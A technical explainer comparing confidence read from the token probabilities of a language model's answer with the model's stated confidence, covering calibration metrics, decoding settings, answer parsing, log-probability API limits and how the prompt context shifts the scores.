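# Reading a language model's confidence from the likelihood of its final answer, compared with asking the model to state it

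## Two ways to read a model's confidence, and what calibration means

A language model's confidence in an answer is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that should track how likely the answer is to be right. The two main ways to get this number are to compute it from the probabilities the model assigned to the text of its answer and to ask the model to state it. The two methods often give different numbers for the same answer.

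*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, gives an example in which a model was asked "What seems to be the theme of the image?" and correctly chose "playing guitar" from four options. The model stated 59% confidence in that option and 41% in "music", but the figure from its token probabilities was 90%. An evaluator would think the model was wavering if they saw only its stated confidence, and nearly sure if they saw only the token figure. The token figures for the four options add up to 300%, so they are not shares of one distribution, and it is safer to treat the 90% as a score than as a probability.

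Stated confidence can also be higher than the confidence read from token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options. On average, stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence read from token probabilities on the same questions. The models were right only 16 to 29% of the time, so the token probabilities were the better guide to accuracy. We can't tell which figure was better for the guitar picture, because a single right or wrong answer is compatible with both 59% and 90% confidence. Judging a confidence score requires many answers and a clear understanding of what the score represents.

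### From logits to a score for an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Software usually reports the logarithm of a token's probability, called the log-probability.

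Most answers run to several tokens. The model gives the first answer token a probability after the context, the second a probability after the context and the first token, and so on. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these conditional probabilities:

$$p(a \mid \text{context}) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(a_t \mid \text{context}, a_{<t})$$

$L$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $a_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the answer has probability 0.36.

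The trouble with the product is that it shrinks as answers get longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, although the model was never less than 90% sure of its next token. The usual remedy is the length-normalised likelihood, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(a_t \mid \text{context}, a_{<t})\right)$$

This is 0.71 for the three-token answer and 0.9 for the ten-token answer. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare exam questions, uses the same quantity to pick among answer options, and computes it from logarithms because multiplying many small probabilities is numerically unstable. "Logit-derived confidence" means this quantity unless stated otherwise. Other measures are possible, such as using only the first token's probability.

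The 0.36 is how often the model would produce those three tokens if it drew each one at random from its own distribution. The normalised score, 0.71, is not the probability of anything in particular, and the normalised scores of all possible answers can sum to more than 1. Kim and Kang (2026) add in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the score depends on the text before the answer, so the same answer scores differently after a bare question than after a longer prompt.

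Even the unnormalised probability applies only to one wording of a claim. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, point out that if a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability even when the model's confidence in the claim is high. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, give the example of a question about how to describe a boy who had practised for months for his driving test. The right answer scored 0.04 when worded as "devoted" and 0.94 when worded as "dedicated".

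In principle, verbalised confidence avoids the problem of wording, since "I am 80% sure" is about the claim. But *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence, starts from the observation that "Confidence: 80%" is itself a sequence of tokens. The model generates it through the same softmax as the rest of its output, and the probability of the token "80" is a different number from the stated 80%. Nothing in this process ties the stated figure to the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that the stated figure conflates whether the model has any internal signal of its uncertainty with whether it puts that signal into words accurately.

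### Three quantities called "logit-based"

In this literature, "logit-based" and near-synonyms such as "token-level" and "logprob-derived" refer to at least three different quantities. An example from Lin and colleagues helps to distinguish them. Asked "What is 952 – 55?", GPT-3 answers 897 and states a confidence of 61%.

One logit-based measure of confidence is the likelihood of the answer, computed from the probabilities of the tokens that spell "897" after the question. Lin and colleagues call it the "answer logit".

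Another method needs a multiple-choice version of the question. If 897 is option B, the evaluator reads the probability of the letter "B" and ignores the text of the option. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) instructs the model to output only a letter, takes the logits of A, B, C and D at the end of the prompt, and applies the softmax to those four alone. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) rescales over five letters in the same way and calls the result logprob-derived confidence. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, uses the probability of the chosen letter without rescaling, so the definition of an option-letter score may differ slightly between papers.

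The last is P(True), in which the evaluator shows the model the question and the proposed answer 897, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the token "True". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes P(True) as "a logit-based method". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses "logit-based" for the same idea, with the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

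These three scores measure different things. The likelihood depends on the answer's wording and length. The probability of an option letter avoids this because a letter is normally a single token, but it is relative to the options listed. The model divides its probability among the four options even if it would rate them all implausible. P(True) is the model's assessment of a finished answer, so it is more like stated confidence than like the likelihood, even though it is computed from logits. A finding that "logit-based confidence is badly calibrated" may therefore hold for only one of the three. The safest way to tell which score a study used is to check its methods section for which tokens' probabilities it read and what text came before them.

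### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of right answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. In symbols, for every value $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Ranking, which many papers call discrimination, is a separate property from calibration. A confidence score ranks well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, regardless of the actual values.

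Three metrics do most of the work. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Higher is better, and 0.5 is chance level.

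Suppose a model answers ten questions. Five answers get confidence 0.9, and three of them are right. The other five get 0.5, and two of those are right.

For the ECE, the first group has accuracy 0.6 and a gap of 0.3, and the second has accuracy 0.4 and a gap of 0.1. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

For the Brier score, the three right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the two wrong ones 0.81 each. The five answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each, right or wrong. The total is 2.90, more than half of which comes from the two confident mistakes. Dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.29.

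AUROC compares each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones, which gives 25 pairs. In 9 pairs the right answer has the higher confidence, in 4 the wrong one does, and 12 are ties. Counting each tie as one half, as Kim and Kang do, gives (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write the definition with a strict "greater than", which taken literally would count ties as zero and give 9/25, or 0.36, for the same ten answers. This difference especially affects stated confidence if a model keeps returning the same few round numbers, because that produces many ties.

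Keeping the ten answers and changing only the confidence figures shows how far the metrics can come apart.

| Confidence assigned to the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the first five, 0.5 for the rest | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 for the first five, 0.4 for the rest | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 for all ten | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 for every right answer, 0.1 for every wrong one | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1.00 |

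The second row ranks the answers in the same order as the first, so AUROC is unchanged, but the calibration error falls to zero. The third row illustrates the standard objection to relying on ECE alone, which is that a score that always equals the model's overall accuracy has zero calibration error but cannot distinguish one answer from another. Matta and colleagues and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both raise this objection. The scores in the last row separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly but are useless as probabilities.

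The Brier score reflects both properties. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the reported probabilities are the true ones. But because it combines both properties in one number, a Brier score of 0.25 could come from confidence that is perfectly calibrated but separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, or from confidence that separates them well but is badly calibrated. Reporting ECE and AUROC together makes it easier to tell which problem a model has.

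Matta and colleagues also point out that calibration depends on both the confidence score and the set of questions, which is easy to forget when quoting benchmark figures. The constant 0.5 in the table is perfectly calibrated on the ten answers but would be badly calibrated on a harder set where the model gets two out of ten right.

### What an evaluator does with the number

Confidence scores are most commonly used for abstention, where the system answers when confidence is high and declines when it is low. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four, and declining earns zero. Answering then raises the expected total only when the chance of being right is above 0.8. With the confidence scores in the first row of the table, the system would answer the five questions at 0.9, get three right and two wrong, and lose five points. With those in the second row, it would decline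 all ten questions and lose no points. Both sets of confidence scores rank the answers identically, so the five-point difference comes entirely from calibration.

Escalation works much the same way, except that doubtful cases go to a more reliable person or system. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that hands over to a doctor, and Matta and colleagues mention passing hard questions to a stronger model. If people can check only a fixed number of answers, say five out of ten, only the ranking matters. Checking the five answers with the lowest confidence catches three of the five errors under either of the first two rows and all five under the last, even though the last row is poorly calibrated.

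An evaluator may also want to know whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. If only one of them has low confidence on its mistakes, only that one gives users a way to find the wrong answers, and accuracy does not measure this difference. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

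### Where the two measurements came from

The likelihood reading grew out of work on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. The softmax probability of the chosen label serves as the classifier's confidence. Guo and colleagues found that a modern image network with 110 layers was far more confident than it was accurate, whereas the confidence of an older five-layer network roughly matched its accuracy. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) applied the same measurement to BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models fine-tuned to choose among labels or candidate continuations. The models were well calibrated on familiar data, but less consistently so on other data. For example, RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.8 percentage points on commonsense reasoning questions like those it had trained on, and 11.9 on a harder set built to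 mislead such models.

Jiang and colleagues then moved from labels to generated text, multiplying the token probabilities of each candidate answer and dividing by the total over all the candidates. When they asked whether these probabilities were calibrated for T5, BART and GPT-2, their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". On one hard multiple-choice set, a version of T5 fine-tuned for question answering had an accuracy of 0.44 and an ECE of 0.22. Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and introduced P(True). Jiang and colleagues had scored the text of the answers, whereas Kadavath and colleagues scored the option letters and used different, mostly much larger models. It is hard to say how much of the difference in results came from the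 models and how much from the measurement.

Lin and colleagues introduced stated confidence in the same year. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with the model's actual accuracy on problems of that type, and then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, stated confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.22. The answer's likelihood scored 0.37, worse than a constant guess (0.34), which is roughly what one would expect if the likelihood is split among the right answers. On multiplication and division, where each problem has one right answer, the likelihood did better, scoring 0.10 against 0.16 for stated confidence. The comparison favoured stated confidence overall, because only that method had been trained for the task.

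Model developers have mostly left both measurements to others. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

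## Fixing the decoding and extracting the final answer

Developers rarely publish calibration results, so evaluators usually have to measure calibration themselves. To derive confidence from logits, they need the model's answer as a string, the tokens that spell it, and each token's log-probability. Getting these is mostly bookkeeping, but the errors can be large and easy to miss.

### The procedure

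Giving the answer a marked place in the output helps a program find it. Kim and Kang ask the model to write its answer after the label "Guess:". In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) end the prompt for multiple-choice questions with "Answer:" and tell the model to reply with exactly one letter.

The model then generates every answer using the same stated decoding rule, usually greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. A parser, a small program that searches the output, then extracts the answer. Kim and Kang's parser takes the first non-empty text after "Guess:" or, if the model left out the label, the first line that is not a label.

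The parser returns characters, whereas the probabilities belong to tokens, so the evaluator has to work out which tokens the answer covers. These tokens are the answer span. In pseudocode:

```
for each question:
    prompt = fill_template(question)
    output = generate(prompt, decoding="greedy", max_tokens=32)
    save(output)                             # text, tokens, log-probabilities

    answer, start, end = parse(output.text)  # string and character positions
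    if answer is missing:
        mark question as unparsed
        continue

    span  = tokens of output that overlap characters start to end
    score = exp(mean log-probability of the tokens in span)
    label = is_correct(answer, reference)
```

Suppose the model writes "Answer: Canberra", with the city's name split into two tokens, " Can" and "berra", that have probabilities 0.80 and 0.99. The span is those two tokens, and the score is 0.89. The score excludes the tokens for "Answer" and the colon, even though the model generated them. For open-ended questions, Nikas and colleagues average over every generated token, which is the same calculation only if the model writes only the answer.

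The log-probabilities can come from the generation itself or from forced scoring, in which the evaluator gives the model the preceding text and the answer, and reads the probability of each answer token without generating anything. In principle, both methods give the same numbers if the tokens match exactly, because a model's computation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that supplying an answer as context produces the same internal representation as generating it. Scoring the answer after a different prompt changes the numbers, and splitting it into different tokens can change them too. Kim and Kang apply forced scoring to the parsed string, so the tokens they score may not be the ones the model generated.

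### What fixed decoding settles and what it leaves open

Greedy decoding gives one answer per question. If a model gives "Canberra" probability 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, random sampling returns Sydney on about four runs in ten. An evaluator who sampled once to grade the answer and again to get its probability could pair Sydney's correctness label with Canberra's probability. With greedy decoding, the label and the probability both refer to Canberra. When comparing methods, Kim and Kang require the token score, the stated confidence and the correctness label to describe the same answer.

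However, a greedy answer doesn't show how probable the alternatives were. If "Canberra" has probability 0.6, the remaining 0.4 might belong to "Sydney" or to another wording of the same answer. Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer because it picks the most likely token at each step. Suppose "The" is the most likely first token, with probability 0.5, but its most likely continuation has probability 0.4, for a total of 0.20. "Canberra" might have probability 0.4 as the first token and a continuation with probability 0.99, for a total of about 0.40, but greedy decoding would never reach it.

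Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical output on every run. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on the hardware and on how many questions the software processes together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then builds the rest of its answer on a different token.

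Software usually pads the shorter inputs in a batch with filler tokens to make them all equally long. This padding changed the scores for Qwen3.5-9B, one of Kim and Kang's five main models, so they scored its answers one at a time.

Different programs can also compute different log-probabilities for the same text. In a forum thread, *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user compared two common programs for running open models and found a relative error of less than 1%. One suspected cause was that vLLM had generated the answer token by token, while the Hugging Face program had processed the whole text in one pass. The same difference in processing exists between reading log-probabilities during generation and recomputing them afterward. This is one user's report, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of the error. A 1% error in a log-probability of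 −0.5 moves the probability from 0.607 to 0.604. That hardly matters for calibration, but it could change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

Evaluators have less control over hosted models. OpenAI's API has a seed setting intended to make outputs repeatable, but according to the developer reference page *Create chat completion*, the setting is deprecated and "Determinism is not guaranteed". Saving each output and scoring the saved copy is safer than relying on the model to generate the same answer again.

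### How decoding settings change the reported numbers

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software divides every logit by the temperature $T$ before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 2, the original probabilities would become 0.55 and 0.45 after rescaling. If the model is right on 60% of such questions, its confidence in the same answers is calibrated at temperature 1 but nine percentage points too high at temperature 0.5.

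Temperature can also change how questions rank by confidence. For example, one question might have two possible answers, with probabilities 0.52 and 0.48 at temperature 1, while another has twelve, one with probability 0.45 and the rest with 0.05 each. The model is then more confident on the first question. At temperature 0.5, its confidence is 0.54 on the first and 0.88 on the second, so the order reverses and AUROC may change along with ECE.

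As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Greedy decoding corresponds to this limit, so an evaluator who decoded greedily and read the probabilities after temperature scaling would measure a confidence of 1 for every answer.

Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, top-k with $k = 2$ raises the top token's probability from 0.5 to 0.625, and top-p with $p = 0.9$ keeps three tokens and raises it to about 0.53. Discarded tokens get probability zero, so an answer that contains one has an adjusted likelihood of zero.

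A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, including tokens in the prompt in common implementations. This is a problem for reading-comprehension questions, where the right answer is usually in the passage. The usual method divides a positive logit by the penalty. Suppose the right token appears in the passage and has a logit of 10.0, while a wrong token does not appear and has a logit of 9.8. Their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. A penalty of 1.05 cuts the right token's logit to 9.52, which raises the wrong token's probability to 0.57, so greedy decoding picks the wrong token.

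A model's repetition penalty still applies when sampling is turned off. Kim and Kang disabled sampling but otherwise kept each model's released generation settings, which included a repetition penalty of 1.05 for the Qwen2.5 models. The penalty could change which answer they scored, but it should not have altered the score itself because they computed the scores in a separate pass.

Software differs in whether the log-probabilities it reports include these adjustments. By default, vLLM returns values from the model's raw output, before temperature and penalties. The `processed_logprobs` option returns them after all adjustments, including top-k and top-p. vLLM's previous engine behaved differently by default, so the same script may give different numbers on an older installation.

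Raw values are better for most calibration work because they stay comparable when someone changes the sampling settings. Processed values make sense for measuring how often a deployed system would produce a given answer. If the documentation doesn't make clear which kind the software reports, an evaluator can run the same prompt at temperatures 1 and 0.5 and compare the log-probability of the same first token. A difference larger than rounding error means the software reports processed values.

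### How extraction goes wrong

Most tokenisers treat "Canberra" with a space in front and "Canberra" without one as different token sequences. After "Answer:" a model will normally continue with the version that has the space. If an evaluator force-scores the other version, the first token will have a very low probability and the remaining tokens will have normal ones. Kim and Kang put a space before the answer when it follows "Answer:" or "Guess:", but not when it opens the model's reply, so its first token can differ between the two cases. They also tokenise the context and the answer separately before joining them, because tokenising them together could merge characters from both into one token.

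A single token may also cover the answer's last character and the full stop or line break after it. The evaluator has to include the whole token or leave it out, and should make the same choice for every answer. Turning the span back into text and comparing it with the parsed string will catch most of these cases.

Models often bold an answer by putting asterisks around it. If the parser keeps the asterisks as part of the answer, their probabilities affect its score. In the Canberra example, suppose the opening asterisks have probability 0.30, because the model would more often have written plain text, and the closing ones have probability 0.99. Including them lowers the score from 0.89 to 0.70, although the model is no less sure of the city. Kim and Kang did not strip asterisks, and 342 of the 3,837 scored answers from Ministral-3-8B, about 9%, kept them. Leftover asterisks could also make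 a correct answer count as wrong under an exact-match rule.

Reading the answer from the wrong position can do far more damage. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, the default scorer took the first character of the output as the model's answer. This worked when the model replied with a letter, but one prompt asked it to reason first, and many outputs then began with words like "The" or "Let". On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, average accuracy across the other prompts was 71 to 90%, depending on the model. With the reasoning prompt, all five models scored between 10 and 20%, below the 25% that guessing would give, which strongly suggests that the scorer was at fault. Token confidence read from the first position would have been equally misleading, because it would have been the probability of a word like "The".

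The study repaired the same outputs in two ways. Searching the text for phrases such as "Final answer:" recovered 94% of the lost accuracy on average. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of the output and letting the model generate only A, B, C or D recovered 103%, so the repaired accuracy was slightly higher than with the other prompts. The text search did worst on Qwen-2.5-7B, recovering 76%, because the model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the 256-token limit. Forcing a letter avoids this problem but also produces an answer when the model had not reached one.

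Token limits can also cut off an output before the part the evaluator needs. Kim and Kang allowed 32 tokens for an answer followed by a stated probability. Their lowest parse rate was 90%, for Ministral-3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's long answers often used up the limit before the probability line. Longer answers were therefore more likely to be missing from the data, so the missing rows were not a random sample. If many outputs are exactly as long as the limit, they were probably cut off.

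Many parsers have a fallback for outputs that don't follow the requested format. If Kim and Kang's parser found no "Probability:" label, it took the first standalone number between 0 and 1 in the output. Such a rule could pick up a number from the answer itself, for instance when the answer to an arithmetic question is 0.5. The fallback supplied the stated confidence in 331 of 19,604 rows. When Kim and Kang removed those rows, their main result barely changed (the average shift in ECE was 0.288 instead of 0.287). Counting fallback rows and repeating the analysis without them is an easy way to check whether the fallback affects the results.

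### Outputs that no parser can read

Kim and Kang drop rows with a missing answer or a missing stated confidence. When Nikas and colleagues ask for stated confidence, they count an output as wrong at maximum confidence unless it has both a valid answer and a valid confidence. This choice can change the result considerably. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and the parser can read 90 of the outputs. All 90 answers have confidence 0.70, and 63 are right. Dropping the other 10 outputs gives an accuracy of 70%, which matches the average confidence. Counting them as wrong at confidence 1.0 lowers accuracy to 63% and raises average confidence to 0.73.

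| Treatment of the ten unparsed outputs | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Counted as wrong at confidence 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The model looks perfectly calibrated in the top row. In the bottom row it looks overconfident, and its confidence appears to rank answers worse than chance, although the 90 readable answers are the same in both rows.

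Dropping unreadable outputs makes a model look better than it is if those outputs come mostly from hard questions. Two models with different parse rates are also then scored on different sets of questions. Counting parsing failures as confident mistakes keeps the questions fixed, but it treats a formatting problem as overconfidence. Nikas and colleagues found that parsing failures were especially common for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on one dataset, so any change in its measured calibration after that fine-tuning could come partly from formatting.

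The worst-case rule can also bias a comparison between the two kinds of confidence. On multiple-choice questions, Nikas and colleagues read token confidence directly from the probabilities of the four letters, which requires no parsing, so only stated confidence can incur the penalty. They found that stated confidence was much less well calibrated, and this rule may explain some of the gap.

An average parse rate can hide the problem. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, one wording of the prompt made only 0.2% to 4.6% of Mistral-7B's stated confidences readable on three of five datasets. Under three other wordings, the rates ranged from 29% to 100%, so an average over all of them would have looked moderate. It makes sense to report the parse rate for each combination of model, dataset and prompt, and to calculate the results under both treatments. If the conclusion depends on the treatment,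 the parser needs fixing before anyone interprets the calibration figures.

### Which APIs return log-probabilities

All of this assumes the evaluator can get the log-probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues note that most deployed models do not expose them. For some models, though, OpenAI's API can return the log-probability of each output token and, through the `top_logprobs` setting, those of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position.

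OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings unless reasoning effort is "none", meaning the model does not reason before it answers. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have this option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so evaluators cannot get log-probabilities or request greedy decoding from the latter two.

Even when reasoning is off, the log-probabilities of alternative tokens may be unavailable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning effort set to "none". GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when users asked for two or more alternatives. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 could return 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These are users' tests, and the behaviour may have changed since. The chosen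 token's log-probability is enough to calculate the likelihood of a generated answer, but comparing the options in a multiple-choice question usually requires the alternatives as well.

Older models are only a temporary way around these limits, because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to repeat measurements made on them through the API. OpenAI's chat interface also returns log-probabilities only for text the model generates, so it does not support forced scoring of an answer the evaluator supplies.

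Most of these restrictions don't apply to open-weight models, because the evaluator runs the software. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* used vLLM to collect 200 alternative tokens at the answer position. vLLM can also return log-probabilities for prompt tokens, which makes forced scoring possible. For these requests it reprocesses the whole prompt instead of reusing stored computation, so scoring many answers after the same long prompt can be slow.

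## Choosing the text the answer is scored after

An answer's token probabilities depend on the text before it, called the scoring context, so the evaluator has to choose that text. Some of it is easy to overlook, such as the markers a chat model's template adds to show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The template may also add other text. For example, Kim and Kang report that the template for the Qwen2.5 models inserts a sentence identifying the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud.

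The prompt's effect on answer probabilities was already clear with GPT-3. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the model a few labelled film reviews and then a new one, and compared the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word. With four examples in the prompt, changing only their order could move the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. When "N/A" replaced the new review in one prompt, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

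Their remedy, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability it gets after "N/A". If a review gets 60% for "Positive", the adjusted scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the prediction changes to "Negative". The method only removes the prompt's bias toward one label. Despite its name, it is not meant to match confidence to accuracy, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a separate goal.

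In those experiments, a new prompt could change the model's answer as well as the probabilities. Measuring the prompt's effect on the score alone requires a fixed answer, which forced scoring allows.

### The same answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang tested five open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. The 20 combinations of model and dataset, which they call settings, had 734 to 1,155 answers each. They prompted each model for its best guess, as short as possible, and the probability that the guess was correct. Keeping the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, they computed the answer's length-normalised likelihood in three contexts.

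| Scoring context | Text before the answer | Mean score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | The user's message has the question and "Answer:", and the reply opens with the answer | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| "Answer:" slot | The user's message has only the question, and the reply opens with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Generating prompt | The user's message has the original prompt, and the reply opens with "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

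The models' confidence in their answers appeared low when the answers were scored after the bare question, but fairly high when the same answers were scored after the prompt used to generate them.

The context also changed how the answers ranked. AUROC, which depends only on that ranking, was higher with the generating prompt than with the bare question in all 20 settings.

The nearly identical averages in the ECE column are misleading. Switching from the bare question to the generating prompt changed a setting's ECE by 0.287 on average, but the change was an increase in some settings and a decrease in others. The mean score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings with the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 with the generating prompt. Which context was better calibrated therefore depended on the model's accuracy. The generating prompt gave the lower ECE in eight of the ten settings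 with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%. Low scores are close to low accuracy even if they carry little information about individual answers, so the bare question's advantage on hard datasets is not a strong reason to use it.

### What in the prompt changes the score

The generating prompt differs from the bare question in several ways, so Kim and Kang added its parts one at a time. They combined four versions of the user's message with two openings for the reply and scored the same answers in all eight combinations.

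| User's message | Mean score after "Answer:" | Mean score after "Guess:" | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Question with a request for only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full prompt | 0.612 | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.757 |

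The largest change came from asking for only a short guess. With "Answer:" at the start of the reply, this instruction raised the mean score from 0.185 to 0.562 and AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the reply had much less effect, as the previous table shows. Each part's contribution depends on the order in which the evaluator adds them. For instance, replacing "Answer:" with "Guess:" raised AUROC by 0.062 after the question alone but hardly changed it after the short-guess instruction.

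A likely explanation is that a chat model often answers a plain question in a full sentence. It might begin with "The capital of Australia is", which leaves little probability for "Canberra" as the first word even if the model is sure of the city. Kim and Kang did not test this explanation directly, but it would explain both the low scores and the change in ranking. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of replying to one question with just the answer, and when it does, it gives the right city 95% of the time. On another question it has a 60% chance of replying with just the answer, but when it does, it gives the answer being scored only half the time. Scored after the questions alone, the two answers have probabilities of about 0.10 and 0.30. An instruction that made the model always reply with just the answer would change these to 0.95 and 0.50, which reverses their order.

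Asking for a probability raised the mean score from 0.663 to 0.732 when the reply began with "Guess:", but left AUROC almost unchanged. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on eight classification tasks, using the candidate-normalised probability, which is the chosen option's probability divided by the total for all the options. For instruction-tuned models, the average was 0.875 with a confidence request and 0.881 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. For base models, which have had no post-training, removing the request raised the average from 0.569 to 0.617 with one prompt template. The models chose their answers again under each prompt, whereas Kim and Kang held the answer fixed. Normalisation could also explain the small effect in instruction-tuned models, because it ignores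 any probability the model gives to other ways of beginning the reply.

Rewording an instruction without changing what it asks for seems to matter much less. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) wrote ten versions of an answer prompt, with phrases such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they compared the scores from the prompts whose answers had the same meaning. When the score was the answer's likelihood, its standard deviation averaged only 0.06 on the science questions in SciQ and 0.05 on PopQA, another question-answering dataset. They report these results as robustness scores of 0.94 and 0.95, which are 1 minus the average standard deviation.

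This is compatible with the shift from 0.149 to 0.732 because all ten prompts told the model to be concise and none was a bare question. Xia and colleagues therefore show that the score is fairly stable when the same request is reworded, while Kim and Kang show that it can change greatly when the request itself changes. The robustness figure is also an average, so the score for an individual question may vary much more.

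### Larger models, base models and multiple choice

The effect persists in larger models. Kim and Kang repeated the comparison on Ministral-3-14B and on Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. AUROC was higher with the generating prompt on every dataset, and the average gain for each model was between 0.20 and 0.30. The gain for the original models was 0.19.

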